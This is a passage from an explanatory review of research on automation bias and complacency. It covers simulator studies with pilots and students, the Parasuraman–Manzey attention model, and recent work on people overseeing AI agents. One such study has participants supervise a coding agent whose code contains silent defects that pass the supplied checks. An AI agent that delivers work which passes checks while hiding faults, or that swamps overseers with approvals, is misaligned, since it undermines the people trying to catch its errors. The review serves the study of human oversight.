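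Similar arguments are now made about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the burden of overseeing agents falls almost entirely on users, who get few of the tools they need. An agent can produce plans and actions faster than anyone can properly review them, and it may ask for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they are approving. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses and displays that help users regain their understanding of what the agent is doing, and organisations to rotate overseers and teach them to recognise fatigue.

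Their position paper argues for these measures but doesn't test them. It also lists automation-induced complacency among the obstacles to oversight. People can evidently hold designers responsible and still find the concept useful.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, and override or reverse them. Most of these abilities depend heavily on design. For example, an overseer can reverse an action only if the software allows it. Staying alert to one's own bias depends more on the person, and experimenters have had little success preventing automation bias by instructing people about it.

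Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. They recommend that some people check individual outputs as they appear, while others track the system's performance over many cases and retrain or redesign it when necessary. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), researchers there want organisations to test AI systems and their users together, with the AI performing well, moderately and badly.

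A hospital using the AI from the heart-sound trial could follow both pieces of advice. A team could compare the AI's recommendations with confirmed diagnoses across hundreds of patients and spot the decline without relying on any physician's vigilance.

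## How far are complacency and automation bias the same thing?

Omission errors, such as overlooking a fault because no alarm sounded, look much like the missed failures in complacency research. Commission errors, such as shutting down a healthy engine because of a false fire alert, look rather different and could have a different cause.

### Missed events and wrong instructions

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found both kinds of error among airline pilots in a simulator study published in 1998. Omission errors reached 55 per cent. When a false alert reported an engine fire, every pilot shut the engine down, and 67 per cent later recalled supporting signs that had not been present. But the omission rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often pilots would miss the same events if they had no automation.

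Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that made this comparison, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while also watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions six times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

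Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (about 41 per cent), while those without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65 per cent). Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Overall, students with the aid still performed better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it.

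Skitka concluded that automation bias was not the result of "a general tendency toward complacency", by which she meant a lack of vigilance that people would show with or without automation. This doesn't separate automation bias from the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues studied in 1993, which automation also brings about. Their task was also very similar to hers. For omission errors, the two lines of research were largely measuring the same thing under different names.

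Commission errors need a separate argument, because the person has received an instruction and acted on it. They may still share a cause with omission errors. In the same experiment, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. They reported this feeling after the task, though, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight.

### Does the same remedy work for both?

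If both kinds of error came from the same lapse, a remedy for one should help with the other. In a second experiment described in Skitka's report, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. In each pair, a "co-pilot" helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems. Neither kind of error changed significantly when students worked in pairs, were told that they must verify every instruction, or saw the word "Verify" added to each instruction on the screen.

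One kind of training did help students reject wrong instructions. Those who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the standard training. But they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else. The two kinds of error might have different causes. A simpler possibility is that an instruction on the screen prompts forewarned people to check, while nothing prompts them to check when an event is unannounced.

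Holding people accountable has had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reported that students showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) tried to make people more attentive through instructions about engagement and accountability. When a diagnostic aid first failed, people's diagnoses suffered significantly, and the instructions made comparatively little difference. Reading that they are accountable may not affect people in the same way as expecting to answer to someone.

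### Recording what people check

These error counts don't show whether people checked anything before making an error. Elin Bahner, Manzey and colleagues studied this using a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When a fault occurs, a red alarm comes on and an automated aid diagnoses the cause. The operator can accept the diagnosis straight away or first look at readings such as tank levels and flow rates. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then appears for ten seconds, so the log shows exactly which readings the operator opened. Operators also have to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to a communications icon.

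The researchers worked out in advance which readings an operator would need to verify each diagnosis. Simple faults required two readings and harder ones three or four, while the hardest also required the operator to test a change in the system. This gave them the kind of normative model that Moray had demanded. An operator who opened three of four necessary readings had done 75 per cent of the required checking, whether or not the diagnosis was right.

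In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Anke Hüper and Manzey, 21 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. In another experiment that year, by Bahner, Monika Elepfandt and Manzey, 18 of 24 (75 per cent) did. The rates differ so much, even in the same simulation, that neither can serve as a general estimate of how common automation bias is. But in both experiments, most participants who accepted the wrong diagnosis had not checked everything they needed to. Bahner and colleagues also found that people who had experienced wrong diagnoses during training checked more thoroughly afterwards.

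These results are the best evidence that complacency and automation bias overlap. A person who accepts a wrong diagnosis without opening the readings needed to check it has made a commission error and has also monitored the automation less than the norm requires.

In a later experiment with 56 engineering students, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 42 of them used an aid that made 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 (43 per cent) accepted the wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 students working without an aid identified the fault correctly. Yet only seven of those 18 students had skipped any necessary checks. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and the readings clearly contradicted the aid.

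The log shows that students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace, possibly because they noticed nothing unusual in them.

### Looking without seeing

To find out what people had taken in, the same team ran an experiment with 88 students and stopped the simulation as soon as they had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. Each student then had to report which readings they had opened and what these had shown. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, first described the results in 2010. Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis, and they had got there in three ways:

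- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed. Three of these students said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was actually much lower.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway, without giving a clear reason.

The four students in the middle had looked at the information without taking it in. Only four of the 77 students who caught the error could not recall everything they had checked, so forgetting after the simulation stopped is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it could be part of it. Students might have noticed the low flow, accepted the diagnosis anyway, and later remembered a reading that matched it. The pilots who recalled signs of a fire that never existed show that memory can err in this way. The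 timing in the 2012 paper is better evidence of inattention because it was measured during the checking and doesn't depend on memory.

Looking without seeing also happens when people monitor automation that gives no advice. In 1997 Jacqueline Duley and colleagues placed the automated gauges over the tracking display, so that people following the target were also looking at the gauges, but they still monitored the automation poorly. In a flight-simulator study by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007), pilots looked at the indicator showing which mode the automation was in and still made errors about the mode. The officers of the Royal Majesty probably did something similar each time they read the GPS screen. By contrast, the controllers who missed a conflict between aircraft had looked at their radar less.

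A definition of complacency based on how often people check does not fit these cases well. The four students checked as often as the norm required, so by that measure they were not complacent. Mosier and Skitka's definition of automation bias fits them better because it covers failures to process information as well as failures to seek it.

### The 2010 model

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), proposed that complacency and most automation bias both come from the way people allocate attention. In their model, the person, the automated system and the task together determine complacency potential, the person's tendency to attend less to the automation. For example, the person may be inclined to rely on machines, the system may have worked reliably for months, and the task may leave little time for checking.

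A high complacency potential can lead to an attentional bias. An operator of the life-support simulation might open fewer readings, or open them all without thinking about what they show. If the aid is right, this does no visible harm and saves the operator some effort. The same behaviour leads to a commission error if the aid is wrong, and to an omission error if the aid misses a fault. In this account, the operator's inattention explains both errors, and the way the automation fails determines which one occurs.

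Researchers usually measure an individual's complacency potential by questionnaire. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* presents a newer questionnaire and defines complacency broadly enough to include errors of both omission and commission. However, a questionnaire records attitudes, and in the model, complacency potential also depends on the system and the task. A high score therefore does not prove that someone failed to check on a particular day.

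Parasuraman and Manzey added two feedback loops. Every time someone skips a check and nothing bad happens, they learn that the check was unnecessary and become more likely to skip the next one. Other researchers have called this "learned carelessness". When the automation fails and the person notices, they become more careful.

The experiment with 88 students tested both loops. The aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it failed again at the end, two of these 44 accepted its diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 for whom this was the first failure. In the longer, two-hour session, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, against 92 per cent for the others. Their trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking thoroughly even after they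 trusted the aid again.

The evidence for growing carelessness was weaker. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The model predicts the opposite, although with such small numbers the difference could easily be chance. The share of necessary readings that students opened did not fall significantly over the session either. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months or years at work, so two hours may have been too short to see them.

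The feedback loop that makes people more careful also depends on their noticing failures. If they miss a failure and get no sign of it, as in the 1993 experiments, the automation seems to them to have worked again.

The model does not account for the student who saw the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, or for mammogram readers who become stricter about recalls. It also largely assumes that people who attend to an error have the knowledge to recognise it. Because the model does not specify how strongly each influence affects checking, it can be made to fit many results after the fact, which makes it harder to prove wrong than a more precise version would be.

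### Wrong advice and missing advice

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared two kinds of failure in a process-control simulation. Two groups used a decision aid that worked perfectly for several trials. When it first failed, it gave one group wrong advice and the other none. A third group had no aid.

Wrong advice and missing advice both made diagnosis slower and less accurate and increased people's workload. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice, which mainly slowed people down. Wickens and colleagues attributed the effect of wrong advice to automation bias and the effect of missing advice to complacency. They recommended that aids mark less certain diagnoses so that people know when to be wary.

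This does not necessarily mean that two mental processes are at work, because a habit of not checking, shared by both groups, could produce both results. People with a wrong diagnosis could accept it and make an error immediately. Those without a diagnosis would have to find the fault themselves, which would take longer but could still lead to the right answer.

Missing advice is also an imperfect test of complacency. The absence of a diagnosis that normally appears is a clue that something is wrong, and participants in the 1993 experiments got no such clue.

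### Overseeing a coding agent

People who supervise AI agents can make both kinds of error at once, by accepting faulty work and treating a passed test as a sign that nothing is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two others it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the final two it had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

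They fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

In one of the tasks, the code should have added up a customer's charges and subtracted any refunds, but it left out the refunds. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal this. A more useful check would be to enter a charge and an equal refund, which would reveal the error because the balance should then be zero. The table shows where people's checking failed in the 43 tasks.

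| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---:|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Did further checks, but only general ones | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but missed its meaning | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |

In six tasks, people looked no further than they had to. In the five tasks where people missed the meaning of their own evidence, their errors resembled looking without seeing, although some participants may not have understood the output. In 28 tasks, people made an extra effort to check but looked at the wrong things. This could hardly happen in the life-support simulation, because the students had learned which readings went with which fault.

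Skill seems to help programmers fix silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of them, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Successful participants also spent longer on the task, averaging 10.8 minutes against 5.8 for the others, but some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code.

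A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. In the life-support experiment, by contrast, an early failure still had an effect after 20 correct diagnoses, possibly because the students could return to a familiar set of checks, whereas the programmers had to devise new tests for each task.

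In the coding experiment, participants completed two rounds of three tasks and saw how their first solutions had performed before starting the second round. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent, although they did extra checks in about 92 per cent of these tasks in the first round and 91 per cent in the second. The clearest improvement was in recognising the defect, which rose from 31 to 54 per cent. This makes it hard to explain poor oversight by inattention alone. However, the experiment had no group working without an agent, so it can't show how many defects people missed because of the automation. Some might have overlooked the same refund rule in code they wrote themselves.
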